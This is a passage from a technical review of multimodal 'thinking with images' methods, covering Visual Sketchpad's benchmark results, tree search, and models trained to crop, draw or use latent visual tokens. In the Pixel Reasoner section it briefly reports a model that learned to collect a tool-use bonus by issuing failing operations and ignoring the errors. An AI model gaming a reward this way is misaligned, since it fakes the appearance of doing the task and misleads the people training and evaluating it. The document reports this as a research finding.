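The other seven tasks use photographs. V\*Bench, released with SEAL, tests whether models can see small details. MMVP has questions designed to expose weaknesses in encoders like CLIP. The remaining five tasks come from BLINK, which tests visual judgments that people find easy: which of two points is nearer the camera, how objects are positioned relative to each other, which piece completes a picture, and two kinds of matching points across images.

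The gains below are for GPT-4o, in percentage points. The last column gives the standard error of that gain.

| Task (questions) | GPT-4 Turbo | + Sketchpad | GPT-4o | + Sketchpad | Gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry (48) | 37.5 | 45.8 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Maximum flow (128) | 32.8 | 96.8 | 25.0 | 66.3 | 41.3 | 5.7 |
| Isomorphism (128) | 62.5 | 97.6 | 50.8 | 65.3 | 14.5 | 6.1 |
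| Connectivity (128) | 66.0 | 97.6 | 96.1 | 98.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Convexity (255) | 57.0 | 77.3 | 87.2 | 94.9 | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| Parity (383) | 80.5 | 71.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 10.3 | 2.2 |
| Chess winner (257) | 50.4 | 64.2 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| V\*Bench (238) | 52.5 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 80.3 | 14.3 | 4.0 |
| MMVP (300) | 71.0 | 73.3 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Relative depth (124) | 66.1 | 68.5 | 71.8 | 83.9 | 12.1 | 5.2 |
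| Spatial relations (143) | 68.5 | 80.4 | 72.0 | 81.1 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| Jigsaw (150) | 64.7 | 68.5 | 64.0 | 70.7 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Visual correspondence (172) | 48.8 | 52.3 | 73.3 | 80.8 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Semantic correspondence (139) | 30.9 | 42.4 | 48.6 | 58.3 | 9.7 | 6.0 |

Hu and colleagues list 257 questions for V\*Bench, but their set probably had 238. Wu and Xie built the benchmark with 191 questions, and *Investigating Inference-time Scaling for Chain of Multi-modal Thought* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reused Sketchpad and its tasks, lists 238. All four scores from the Sketchpad paper in the V\*Bench row correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 238, but only one does out of 257 and only one out of 191. If the set had 238 questions, the claim that Sketchpad surpasses SEAL compares 80.3% on one set of questions with 75.4% on another, and a gap that small could be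 chance anyway.

The paper does not state how many questions the geometry test has. Its four scores on the test are consistent with 48 questions, as are all the Geometry3K scores that Lin and colleagues report, so GPT-4o's gain of 4.2 points amounts to solving two more problems.

The formula for the last column comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If two scores have standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, their difference has the standard error

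√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of results, question by question. Hu and colleagues do not publish results for single questions, so the table assumes r = 0. That is cautious, since a question that is hard without Sketchpad is usually hard with it too, and a positive r makes the error smaller.

By this measure, six of GPT-4o's gains exceed two standard errors: maximum flow, parity, V\*Bench, convexity, isomorphism and relative depth. Spatial relations and the two kinds of correspondence fall between 1.6 and 1.8, and would exceed two if r were 0.5. The other gains amount to a few questions each, such as three more correct answers on MMVP, three on connectivity and nine on chess. Still, all 14 differences are positive, which would be unlikely if Sketchpad had no effect on GPT-4o.

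GPT-4 Turbo is the exception to these gains. On the parity task, which asks whether a function is even (f(−x) = f(x)), odd (f(−x) = −f(x)) or neither, its accuracy fell by 9.0 points with Sketchpad. That is about 34 of the 383 questions and nearly three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the paper doesn't offer another. Hu and colleagues write that Sketchpad improves the models on every task and that GPT-4 Turbo scores over 90% on both function tasks, but their table gives 77.3% and 71.5%. Plots can easily mislead on parity. A range of x that is not symmetric about zero hides the symmetry, and an almost even function looks even at thumbnail size. In a footnote, they acknowledge that algebra is the right method for people, but they preferred plots because the models made mistakes when working out f(−x).

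The average gain for GPT-4o in mathematics appears in three versions. The abstract gives 12.7 points and the text 11.2, while the seven gains in the table add up to 83.8, an average of 12.0. Maximum flow contributes 41.3 of the 83.8, almost exactly half, and without it the average is 7.1. The figure for photographs, 8.6 points, does agree with the table. (The abstract also credits Sketchpad with 83.9% on spatial reasoning. That is the score for relative depth, and the spatial one is 81.1%.)

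### Against Set-of-Mark and VisProg

Hu and colleagues also tested the two best-known alternatives, VisProg and Set-of-Mark, on the four tasks with one photograph each. They replaced VisProg's old language and question-answering models with GPT-4o, which makes the comparison fairer. They ran Set-of-Mark twice, once with only the marked image and once with the original beside it.

| Task, with GPT-4o | No method | Set-of-Mark, marked image only | Set-of-Mark, both images | VisProg | Sketchpad |
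|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench | 66.0 | 49.0 | 68.1 | 32.4 | 80.3 |
| MMVP | 85.3 | 70.7 | 84.0 | 17.3 | 86.3 |
| Relative depth | 71.8 | 62.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 83.9 |
| Spatial relations | 72.0 | 83.2 | 82.5 | 37.8 | 81.1 |

Set-of-Mark, which marks every region, lowered GPT-4o's score on V\*Bench by 17 points, presumably because the numbers and coloured masks cover the small details that the questions are about. Sketchpad can leave the image unmarked when marks would not help, and it clearly leads on V\*Bench and depth. Set-of-Mark was slightly better on spatial relations, by two or three questions out of 143, which weakens the paper's claim of a new best result on every task.

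Sketchpad's lead over Set-of-Mark on depth is weak evidence that its loop of choosing what to draw and looking at the result helps, because Sketchpad has a depth estimator and Set-of-Mark does not. The paper does not compare the two methods with the same specialist vision models, so it does not separate the effect of the loop from the effect of the tools.

Adding VisProg lowered scores in seven of the eight comparisons across the two models. On relative depth, GPT-4o with VisProg scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its programs probably failed to return a usable answer. Hu and colleagues suggest that errors in the vision modules spread through the program. The balloon example shows how Sketchpad can avoid this.

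### Human plans and finished sketches

Hu and colleagues also compared the models' plans with people's. On the geometry problems, people drew the same auxiliary line as GPT-4o 80% of the time. For the photographs, two people read GPT-4o's full plan for ten problems from each task and rated it valid in 92.8% of cases. Most of the errors came from the specialist vision models or from simple misreadings of the image. The 80% figure is more informative because people had to draw their own line, while raters judging a finished plan tend to be generous. Neither figure measures whether GPT-4o used the line once it had drawn it.

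A second experiment comes closer to that. The researchers took the picture from GPT-4o's last action on four mathematical tasks and gave it to two open models, the 13- and 34-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-NeXT.

| Task | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 13B + finished sketch | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 34B + finished sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 11.1 | 22.2 | 26.1 | 28.3 |
| Maximum flow | 7.8 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 14.1 |
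| Convexity | 50.4 | 50.0 | 81.6 | 87.1 |
| Chess winner | 5.8 | 36.7 | 49.0 | 49.4 |

Hu and colleagues call the improvement consistent, and seven of the eight changes are positive, though several are tiny. The largest is on chess for the smaller model, which scored 5.8% without the drawing. That is far below chance on a question with three possible answers, so the baseline had some problem that a picture of the board fixed. On maximum flow, the LLaVA models scored 10.2% and 14.1% with the same kind of drawing that GPT-4o had, while GPT-4o scored 66.3%. Either the LLaVA models read drawings poorly, or GPT-4o's score did not come from the drawing.

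### How much comes from the picture

In six of the seven mathematical tasks, the model receives the problem as text: a formula, a table of numbers or a line of chess notation. A plot adds no information to the text, but it may still help if the model interprets shapes more easily than formulas. However, the Python code that draws the plot can often compute the answer too.

The paper's prompt for maximum flow includes a small example. Each number is the capacity of the link from the point in that row to the point in that column, counting from zero:

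```
0 1 4
0 0 6
0 0 0
```

The flow runs from point 0 to point 2. Four units can go directly. One more can go by way of point 1, because the link from 0 to 1 carries only one, so the answer is 5. The real test graphs are hardly bigger, with three to five points according to *IsoBench*. And networkx, the library that Sketchpad supplies for drawing graphs, has a function that does the calculation:

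```
G = nx.DiGraph()
G.add_weighted_edges_from(
    [(0, 1, 1), (0, 2, 4), (1, 2, 6)], weight="capacity")
print(nx.maximum_flow_value(G, 0, 2))
```

The program prints 5 without drawing anything, and the model receives the 5 as a text observation. The library has similar functions for connectivity and isomorphism.

Removing only the display function, while keeping the loop, the libraries and the printed output, would show whether the images help beyond the code. Hu and colleagues did not run this experiment, and their appendix gives the prompts, benchmark sizes and costs but no such baseline. Their count of how often the models use each tool covers only the photographs.

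With Sketchpad, GPT-4 Turbo scored 96.8%, 97.6% and 97.6% on the three graph tasks, about what one would expect from a library function with occasional errors. GPT-4o scored only 66.3% on maximum flow and 65.3% on isomorphism. Hu and colleagues regard GPT-4o as better at understanding images, so image understanding cannot explain GPT-4 Turbo's higher scores. Perhaps GPT-4 Turbo more often used the networkx library to calculate the answer, while GPT-4o looked at the drawing. This is a guess, but it fits the scores better than the idea that both models read the graphs from a picture.

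The baseline may also have been weak. For parity, convexity, connectivity, isomorphism and chess, the printed prompts tell the model to start its reply with the answer. Hu and colleagues say they kept *IsoBench*'s format and added only the request for drawing code, so the models without Sketchpad probably had the same instruction. If so, the baseline on these tasks was a direct answer, and a text-only chain of thought might have narrowed the gap.

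The geometry questions raise a different problem, because they include the code that plots the diagram. If the diagram is to scale, a few lines of Python can compute the angle EIC from the coordinates of E, I and C. The paper lists the plotting code as an input for Sketchpad and does not mention it for the baseline. *GeoSketch* (2025), which proposes a rival method, criticizes Sketchpad for relying on manually refined inputs in geometry. *Learning Where Outcomes Change* (2026) tested six models on another geometry benchmark, giving them a diagram, code generated from the diagram, or both. All six did best with both, and the code generally helped more when a model was worse at reading the diagram. In any case, Sketchpad's gain in geometry amounts to only a few questions, since the paper tested 48.

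For photographs, the tools do add information. Depth Anything can estimate distances that GPT-4o misjudges, and cropping a V\*Bench image recovers pixels that the encoder had scaled away. It is uncertain whether a picture is the best way to deliver this information. Hu and colleagues argue that it is, since language cannot easily describe something as dense as a depth map. Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* by giving models the output of a specialist vision model as either a picture or a short structured text on six BLINK tasks. For a depth map, the text gives the range of depths in each cell of a grid and states which neighbouring cells are in front. On average, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.5 points higher with the text. GPT-5 Mini mostly could not order the regions of a depth map from near to far.

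The text versions had an advantage because the program that writes them does much of the interpretation of the image. In the jigsaw task, the text includes a similarity score for each candidate piece, which nearly gives away the answer. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute Sketchpad's gains on depth to the picture itself. The tools must also suit the task. Testing newer models, Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning with Image Generation* that Sketchpad raised Gemini-3.1-Pro from 91.7% to 98.9% on relative depth but lowered GPT-5 from 29.5% to 16.7% on a puzzle-completion test.

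### Sampling and tree search, 2025

Sketchpad follows one chain to its end, so a crash in the code or a poor drawing in round 1 can spoil the answer. Lin and colleagues examined what happens when the model may make several attempts. Their main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-4o. They compared a text-only chain of thought with Sketchpad, each on its own and with four procedures that spend more computing on a question:

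- Self-consistency samples five complete chains and takes the most common answer.
- Best-of-N also samples five chains, but a verifier scores them and the highest score wins.
- Beam search builds the chains a step at a time. It writes four continuations of each of the best four chains so far, and keeps the best four of the 16.
- Monte Carlo tree search, the method made famous by the Go program AlphaGo, grows a tree of steps, and can return to an earlier branch when the current one disappoints.

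In the last procedure, the search picks a branch by the score

V/C + w√(ln C′ / C)

where V is the total of the verifier's scores along that branch, C the number of visits to it, C′ the number of visits to its parent and w a constant, here 1.4. The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours branches that the search has rarely tried. The verifier is GPT-4o-mini again. It judges five times whether the reasoning so far is valid, and the score is the share of "yes" among the five.

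The table shows accuracy in per cent. The BLINK column of the study pools the same five tasks that Hu and colleagues used.

| Task | Direct answer | Text-only chain | Sketchpad | Text-only + tree search | Sketchpad + tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 35.4 | 39.6 | 33.3 | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| Maximum flow | 28.9 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 51.6 | 94.5 |
| Isomorphism | 50.8 | 43.0 | 86.1 | 62.5 | 93.0 |
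| Connectivity | 52.3 | 53.9 | 85.9 | 64.8 | 99.2 |
| Convexity | 90.2 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 94.9 | 96.9 |
| Parity | 72.1 | 77.9 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 86.7 |
| Chess winner | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.7 | 58.4 | 60.3 |
| V\*Bench | 51.7 | 46.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 62.2 |
| MMVP | 64.0 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 74.0 |
| BLINK | 60.7 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 66.2 | 68.7 |

On the three graph tasks, Sketchpad alone beat the text-only chain by 42 points on average. On the other seven, it averaged 0.6 points worse, ranging from 6.3 points below to 3.1 above. On V\*Bench and BLINK it scored lower than both a direct answer and CCoT, which scored 53.4% and 64.4%. Sketchpad thus made large gains on exactly the tasks that networkx can solve by itself. GPT-4o-mini may be too weak to use the vision tools well, since Hu and colleagues had found large gains on V\*Bench with stronger models.

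With tree search, however, Sketchpad led the text-only chain on all ten tasks, by an average of 4.9 points outside the graph tasks. Several of these leads could be due to chance, especially on Geometry3K, where the 6.3-point lead amounts to three problems. The change on V\*Bench is more convincing, since search raised Sketchpad's score by 13 points and the text-only chain's by seven.

Lin and colleagues' error analysis suggests why Sketchpad has more to gain from search. They sorted 100 wrong answers from each of the four procedures by cause. With self-consistency and best-of-N, the most frequent cause was code that failed to run, mostly on photographs, and the model often continued after the failure. The tree methods can drop such a branch. Their most frequent remaining error was a wrong decision, where the verifier did not select the correct answer even though it was among the candidates.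 Increasing the verifier's votes from three to seven raised the score on maximum flow from 89.8% to 97.7% and on Geometry3K from 41.7% to 58.3%.

The effect of Sketchpad depends heavily on which model draws, as tests of two more models show. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 55.5% on maximum flow with a text-only chain and 93.8% with Sketchpad. Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model, scored 35.4% with the text-only chain and 12.5% with Sketchpad. Lin and colleagues conclude that the benefit generalises across models and grows with the model's strength. The second claim is plausible, but the first does not hold for Qwen2-VL on this task, where Sketchpad reached 31.3% even with best-of-N, still below the text-only chain.

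The baselines also changed. Without Sketchpad, the August version of GPT-4o scored 50.0% on maximum flow and 71.1% on connectivity, while Hu and colleagues had measured 25.0% and 96.1% with the May version. These 25-point differences, in opposite directions on nominally the same questions, are larger than most of Sketchpad's gains, so the exact size of any gain in either paper is not very reliable.

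Sketchpad fails in different ways when a question has several images. *OMIBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-image olympiad problems, describes how GPT-4o with Sketchpad focused on one image and neglected the others, made edits that added no information, and failed to line up objects across images.

### The cost of a drawing

Hu and colleagues report the average number of tokens per question with GPT-4o. Connectivity, isomorphism and the two function tasks took between 2,200 and 3,100 tokens, or one to two cents per question. Questions about photographs took between 11,500 and 26,600 tokens, or six to 13 cents. V\*Bench was the most expensive because every patch from the sliding window enters the context. The reported costs all work out to a flat $5 per million tokens. OpenAI charges more for output than for input, so the true costs were a little higher. The list omits geometry, for which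 *GeoSketch* measured about 12,900 input and 1,060 output tokens per problem.

Sketchpad's cost-effectiveness depends on the task. Each additional correct answer cost about 93 cents on V\*Bench, where it gained 34, and $5.90 on MMVP, where it gained three.

With the settings Lin and colleagues chose, tree search can require 180 model outputs for a single question, because it runs for up to 30 iterations and each needs one reasoning step and five verdicts from the verifier. They also varied the token limit for each chain on maximum flow problems, using five-way voting or similar. Sketchpad scored lower than the text-only chain under a tight limit, probably because too few rounds fitted in, and scored higher only when the limit was raised. A vote that mixed text-only and Sketchpad chains beat a vote among chains of either kind alone.

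## Models trained to crop, draw and imagine, 2025 to 2026

Visual Sketchpad gives every model the same prompt and tools, but models differ greatly in how well they use them. In the maximum flow tests by Lin and colleagues, Visual Sketchpad helped GPT-4o and hurt Qwen2-VL-72B. Describing a tool in a prompt gives a model no practice with it, so from 2025 developers trained models to use image operations.

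### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, which crop, zoom in on and rotate a user's image during their chain of thought, without a separate specialist model. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads a photograph of a notebook and asks what it says. o3 finds the writing upside down, rotates the picture and crops the lower part. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini, AI models that think with images* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning taught the models how and when to use tools.

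o3 scored 95.7% on V\*Bench, where GPT-4o had scored 66.0% alone and 80.3% with Sketchpad. But o3 was also a newer model that reasoned at greater length, so the image operations may account for only part of the gain. OpenAI acknowledged that the models sometimes performed redundant operations, misread an image even after the right operation, and reached different answers when they repeated a problem. Both models have since left ChatGPT.

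Prompting a model to sketch can still help when the tools suit the task. In the 2026 tests by Singhi and colleagues, Sketchpad helped Gemini-3.1-Pro on one task and hurt GPT-5 on another.

### Learning when to crop: DeepEyes

*Reliable Thinking with Images* (2026) distinguishes prompt-based methods, which leave the model's parameters unchanged, from training-based ones. It lists two ways to train. In imitation training, the model learns to reproduce worked examples that contain image operations. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

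Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, used reinforcement learning without any worked examples. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that can already give the coordinates of objects, and allowed it one operation, cropping. Training works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and the image and writes a reasoning step.
2. It then either answers or writes the coordinates of one or more boxes.
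3. If it wrote boxes, a program cuts them out of the original image, and the crops join the context as new image tokens. The model returns to step 1, and may crop up to six times.
4. The model makes 16 separate attempts at each question, and each attempt earns a reward.
5. Training raises the probability of attempts that beat the average for that question and lowers the probability of the rest. It ignores the image tokens of the crops, since the model did not write them.

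The reward for an attempt is

R = R_acc + R_format + R_tool (the last term only if the answer is correct)

R_acc rewards a correct answer, R_format penalizes badly structured output, and R_tool is a bonus for having cropped at least once. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), turns the rewards into an advantage for each attempt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

In an invented example, a correct answer gets a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the model cropped the image first. Of four attempts at a question, one crops and is right (1.5), one is right without cropping (1.0), and two are wrong (0 each, although one of them cropped). The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.65, so the normalized advantages are 1.35, 0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. The model gets the bonus for any crop that precedes a correct answer, even if it could have answered without cropping.

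Early in the project, the model rarely cropped and often chose poor regions when it did. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed training questions that the starting model always or never answered correctly, and kept questions about small details only if a crop of the correct region made them solvable.

They tested the result on V\*Bench and on HR-Bench, whose very large photographs contain small targets.

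| Version of the 7B model | V\*Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Trained with a text-only chain of thought | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Trained with crops, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Trained with crops, bonus for any crop | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Trained with crops, bonus only if correct (DeepEyes) | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

DeepEyes gained 18.9 points on V\*Bench, and a version trained without crops gained 17.3, a difference of three questions out of 191. On HR-Bench 4K the version without crops scored slightly higher, although the DeepEyes paper says that cropping did better on every benchmark. Cropping made a clear difference only on the largest images, at 8K, where it added 11.8 points. A November 2026 replication in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* also found a small difference on V\*Bench,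 with scores of 85.5% with the crop tool and 83.3% without it.

The model trained without a bonus soon stopped cropping, so it should have resembled the text-only version, but it scored 22 points lower on HR-Bench 4K. Either the two training set-ups differed in some other way or results vary a lot between training runs. In both cases, the smaller gaps in the table mean little.

The model's cropping changed during the 80 training steps. In the first 20, it cropped more often but in the wrong places. From then until about step 45, it cropped very frequently, and its boxes overlapped the annotated ones better. After that it made fewer crops and wrote shorter responses, while accuracy stayed high. The trained model could also use a rotation tool introduced only in the prompt. On randomly rotated images of text, adding the tool raised its score from 80.1% to 83.6%.

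Outside high-resolution photographs, scores rose by 10.9 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a broad test with real-world images, but by only one to four points on six benchmarks of mathematics and logic. Cropping helps a model see small details, which are seldom what makes a mathematical diagram difficult.

### Other tools and other rewards

Three more projects from 2025 trained models to use image operations, with different tools and different ways to keep the model using them.

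| System | Operations | Imitation training first | During reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | Crop | None | Bonus for a correct answer that used a crop |
| OpenThinkIMG | Detection, segmentation, text recognition, line drawing and others | Tool sequences planned by GPT-4o | +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one |
| Pixel Reasoner | Zoom, choice of video frames | 7,500 examples | Bonus for operations on questions where they are rare |
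| Thyme | Any image processing or calculation the model can code | About 500,000 examples | Less randomness when writing code than when writing text |

In *OpenThinkIMG*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, a toolbox much like Visual Sketchpad's. On a chart, the model can use a tool to draw a horizontal line at a given height and see which bars reach it. GPT-4o planned the example sequences of tool calls, and programs ran the tools to fill in real results. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 28.8 points higher on chart questions than after imitation alone, and 8.7 points higher than GPT-4.1. Part of the 28.8-point gain may come from practice on charts rather than better tool use, as the text-only version of DeepEyes suggests.

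Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, studied why models give up on image operations. A model that is good at reasoning in words and bad at zooming gets more wrong answers when it zooms, so training discourages zooming before the model has become good at it. They call this a learning trap. With ordinary rewards, the share of attempts that used an operation fell from about 55% to zero within 240 training steps. Their remedy changes the reward to

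r′ = r + α · max(H − u, 0) · z + β · min(N − n, 0)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, u is the share of attempts at this question that use an operation, z is 1 if this attempt does so, and n is the number of operations in it. H is the minimum for u, N is the maximum for n, and α and β are weights. If H is 0.3 and the model zooms in on two of 16 attempts, u is 0.125 and each of those two attempts gets a bonus of 0.175α. The bonus disappears once 30% of attempts include an operation. With the bonus, use of the operations dipped, stayed flat for about 150 steps, and then rose to about 80%.

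Some of the worked examples included a deliberate mistake, such as zooming into the wrong area, followed by a correction. A version of the model trained without these mistakes learned to collect the bonus by issuing operations that failed, ignoring the error messages and answering from its text reasoning.

Pixel Reasoner scored 84.3% on V\*Bench, against 70.4% for the model it started from. The version trained without the bonus scored 81.1%, so, as with DeepEyes, most of the improvement was present in a model that no longer used image operations at the end of training. Across four benchmarks, the bonus raised scores by an average of 2.5 points. Scores from different papers are hard to compare, since the *DeepEyes* paper reports 80.6% for Pixel Reasoner on V\*Bench.

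*Thyme* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lets the model write Python, so that one program can crop a region, rotate it and raise its contrast, or do a calculation. Because a single wrong character can stop a program from running, the model writes code at a sampling temperature of 0.0, which always takes the most probable token, and text at 1.0, which allows variety. The program that runs the code also repairs indentation, moves crop boxes back inside the image and stops anything that takes longer than ten seconds.

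Thyme's imitation data includes 100,000 questions that need no code, which teach the model to answer simple questions directly. Rotation was hard to teach because existing models could not turn most randomly rotated photographs upright without being told the angle. The training examples therefore use the known angle. Zhang and colleagues report gains on nearly 20 benchmarks, and list inaccurate crops and useless code among the remaining failures.

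### Geometry: when drawing lowers the score

Geometry problems often need something that cropping can't supply, such as the line IX in Visual Sketchpad's problem about angle EIC. *How RL Unlocks the Aha Moment in Geometric Interleaved Reasoning* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qwen3-VL-8B learned to alternate between reasoning in words and writing code for GeoGebra, a program that draws exact diagrams. Gemini 2.5 wrote the example solutions, and the researchers kept those that passed automatic checks and expert review. They compared four versions of the model on 1,025 school problems.

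| | Imitation training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 68.1 | 71.2 |
| Words and drawings | 62.5 | 74.8 |

Drawing lowered accuracy by 5.7 points after imitation training and raised it by 3.6 points after reinforcement learning. If the two scores in each comparison are independent, these changes are 2.7 and 1.8 standard errors, so the loss is better established than the gain. The true standard errors are probably smaller because both versions answered the same questions.

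Zhang and colleagues argue that imitation rewards the model for producing text that resembles the examples. It learns when a drawing usually appears, but training barely penalizes wrong lines if the drawing's code looks typical. The model then has to reason with a misleading diagram in its context.

Their reinforcement learning method, Faire, rewards the diagram as well as the answer:

R = 1(answer correct) + β (C_geo + C_perc + C_sem)

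C_geo is 1 if the code runs and the figure meets the problem's conditions, such as two lines being perpendicular. C_perc is 1 if a multimodal model judges the picture legible. C_sem is 1 if the code contains the objects mentioned in the reasoning. In the problem about angle EIC, a diagram would fail C_geo if IX were not parallel to BD, and fail C_sem if the reasoning relied on IX but the code never drew it.

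Removing any one of the three checks lowered accuracy from 74.8% to about 66%. Rewarding only code that runs gave 64.3%, below the 71.2% for words alone. In this study, drawing therefore improved accuracy only when the training checked the diagrams closely. Such checking is easier in geometry than in most visual tasks because a program can test whether two lines are parallel.

Even Faire's diagrams often failed the three checks, averaging 45 out of 100, while the model answered 75% of the problems correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 20 on the checks and still answered 78% correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Gemini relies on its text reasoning and that Faire's drawings support its answers. The conclusion about Gemini is plausible, but the one about Faire needs a test of whether altering the diagram changes the answer, because the reward depends on the diagram's quality and not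 on whether the model uses it.

MathCanvas, a 2025 training framework, trains a model to generate diagrams directly instead of writing code to draw them. Its model, Bagel-Canvas, gradually turns random noise into an image, so a line may miss a point it should pass through. *Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) reports that Bagel-Canvas outperformed earlier models on the benchmark released with MathCanvas. The paper also examines whether a model needs to draw at all.

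Its method, AuxCA, shows the model diagrams with the helpful lines already drawn, but only during training. For each token of a solution, it compares the token's probability given the marked diagram with its probability given the original:

d = π(token | marked diagram) − π(token | original diagram)

If the words "drop a perpendicular from D" have a probability of 0.6 with the marked diagram and 0.1 without it, the difference, d, is 0.5. GRPO normally gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but AuxCA multiplies it by 1 + d − (the average d in the attempt), so training concentrates on the words that describe the construction. A correct solution that refers to the added lines gets an extra reward. At test time the model receives only the original diagram and describes its constructions in words.

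The scores below include partial credit. The middle column covers 635 plane geometry problems that need an added line or shape, and the last column covers the whole benchmark.

| Model | Problems that need a construction | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, before training | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| Bagel-Canvas, draws | 39.9 | 34.4 |
| AuxCA, describes in words | 44.6 | 42.2 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8 | 50.9 |
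| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5 | 59.4 |

AuxCA also took 65% less time per problem than Bagel-Canvas. In a published example of a circle problem, both models solved the first part. On the second, Bagel-Canvas drew a line from O to C that did not help, and its calculation went wrong. AuxCA described in words joining B to D and dropping a perpendicular from D, and it found the correct radius.

This comparison is weaker evidence for words over drawings than it seems, because the two models have different starting points and training, and AuxCA's training used drawn diagrams. A model trained on those diagrams with ordinary GRPO already scored 39.4 on the problems that need a construction, about the same as Bagel-Canvas. Together with the Faire results, the comparison suggests that the model mainly has to find the right construction. A drawing then helps if it is accurate, but an inaccurate one can lead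 to a wrong solution.

### Putting parts of the image back into the reasoning

The model in *Visual Scaffolding* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) inserts vectors from the original image into its chain of thought instead of cropping or drawing. When it needs to look at the image, it writes a special token. A small added network then compares the current state of the reasoning with every patch of the image and picks the best matches, normally up to eight. Later reasoning steps can use the vectors for these patches. The patches come from a copy of the image enlarged to twice its width and height, so they carry finer detail than the model's usual image tokens.

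The tests used two kinds of generated picture. In one, the model counts objects of a given type in a cluttered scene. In the other, it follows several crossing curves and identifies which endpoints each connects.

| Model | Counting | Curve tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, before training | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Same training questions, no inserted vectors | 7.4 | 53.1 |
| Visual Scaffolding | 66.4 | 72.5 |
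| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.1 | 68.9 |
| o3 | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| Thyme | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| DeepEyes | 1.9 | 0.3 |

The models trained to crop or write code did very badly here, so skill at finding a small object in a photograph does not carry over to keeping track of many similar objects. Visual Scaffolding had the advantage of training on 72,000 examples from the same generators, with the relevant patches marked. It beat GPT-5.5 on curve tracing by 13 images out of 360, about one standard error, but GPT-5.5 did better on the hardest images (50.0% against 40.8%).

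The fairest comparison is with the model trained on the same questions without inserted vectors, and the gains over that model are large, especially on counting. Some of the improvement may come from the enlarged copy of the image, which that model did not use. A control given the enlarged image from the start would separate the effect of resolution from the effect of processing the image a second time.

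The answers depend on the inserted vectors. When Shao and colleagues replaced them with vectors from other parts of the same picture, in a version that allowed up to 32 patches at a time, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 2.4% on counting and from 59.4% to 2.8% on tracing. The model without any inserted vectors scored 53.1% on tracing, so the model given the wrong vectors followed them even though the original image was still in its context.

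### Reasoning in vectors that nobody sees

Models with latent tokens, such as Mirage, generate visual vectors between sentences, as a kind of mental image. This takes less compute than drawing, but nobody can inspect the vectors, so researchers have to test indirectly whether they have any effect.

Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, tested Mirage and three similar models on 100 questions each. They recorded a model's full chain, then took either its latent vectors or its sentences and removed them, shuffled them, or replaced them with those from another question. They measured the probability the model still assigned to its own answer.

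In most conditions, altering the latent vectors barely changed this probability, while altering the sentences lowered it much more. For Mirage, Luo and colleagues fitted a line between the log-probabilities before and after each change, where a slope of 1 means roughly no effect. The slope was 0.87 when they removed the vectors and 0.59 when they removed the sentences. When they instead substituted vectors or sentences from another question, the slopes were almost equal, at 0.94 and 0.92. They call the weak influence of the latent vectors Mental Simulation Collapse, or latent collapse. Viveiros and Gonçalves likewise found that dummy vectors left accuracy unchanged.

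The usual training has two stages, and neither prevents the collapse:

Stage 1 loss = align(z, ẑ) + γ · text loss

Stage 2 loss = −log p(y | q, v, t, z)

Here z stands for the latent vectors, ẑ for the encoded version of a helpful picture, q for the question, v for the image, t for the text so far and y for the text that should follow. The first stage makes z resemble ẑ but does not require the model to use z. The second stage rewards only the right text, so a model that predicts y from q, v and t alone gets the same loss as one that also uses z. Once the model ignores z, training has almost no signal for improving it. The vectors may still help a little by giving the model extra computation before it writes the next sentence.

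Their remedy, AnchorSim, makes ignoring the vectors costly. At each step it computes the model's predictions twice, with the latent vectors and with them hidden, and rewards a difference between the two:

loss = L_distill − λ · JSD(prediction with z, prediction without z)

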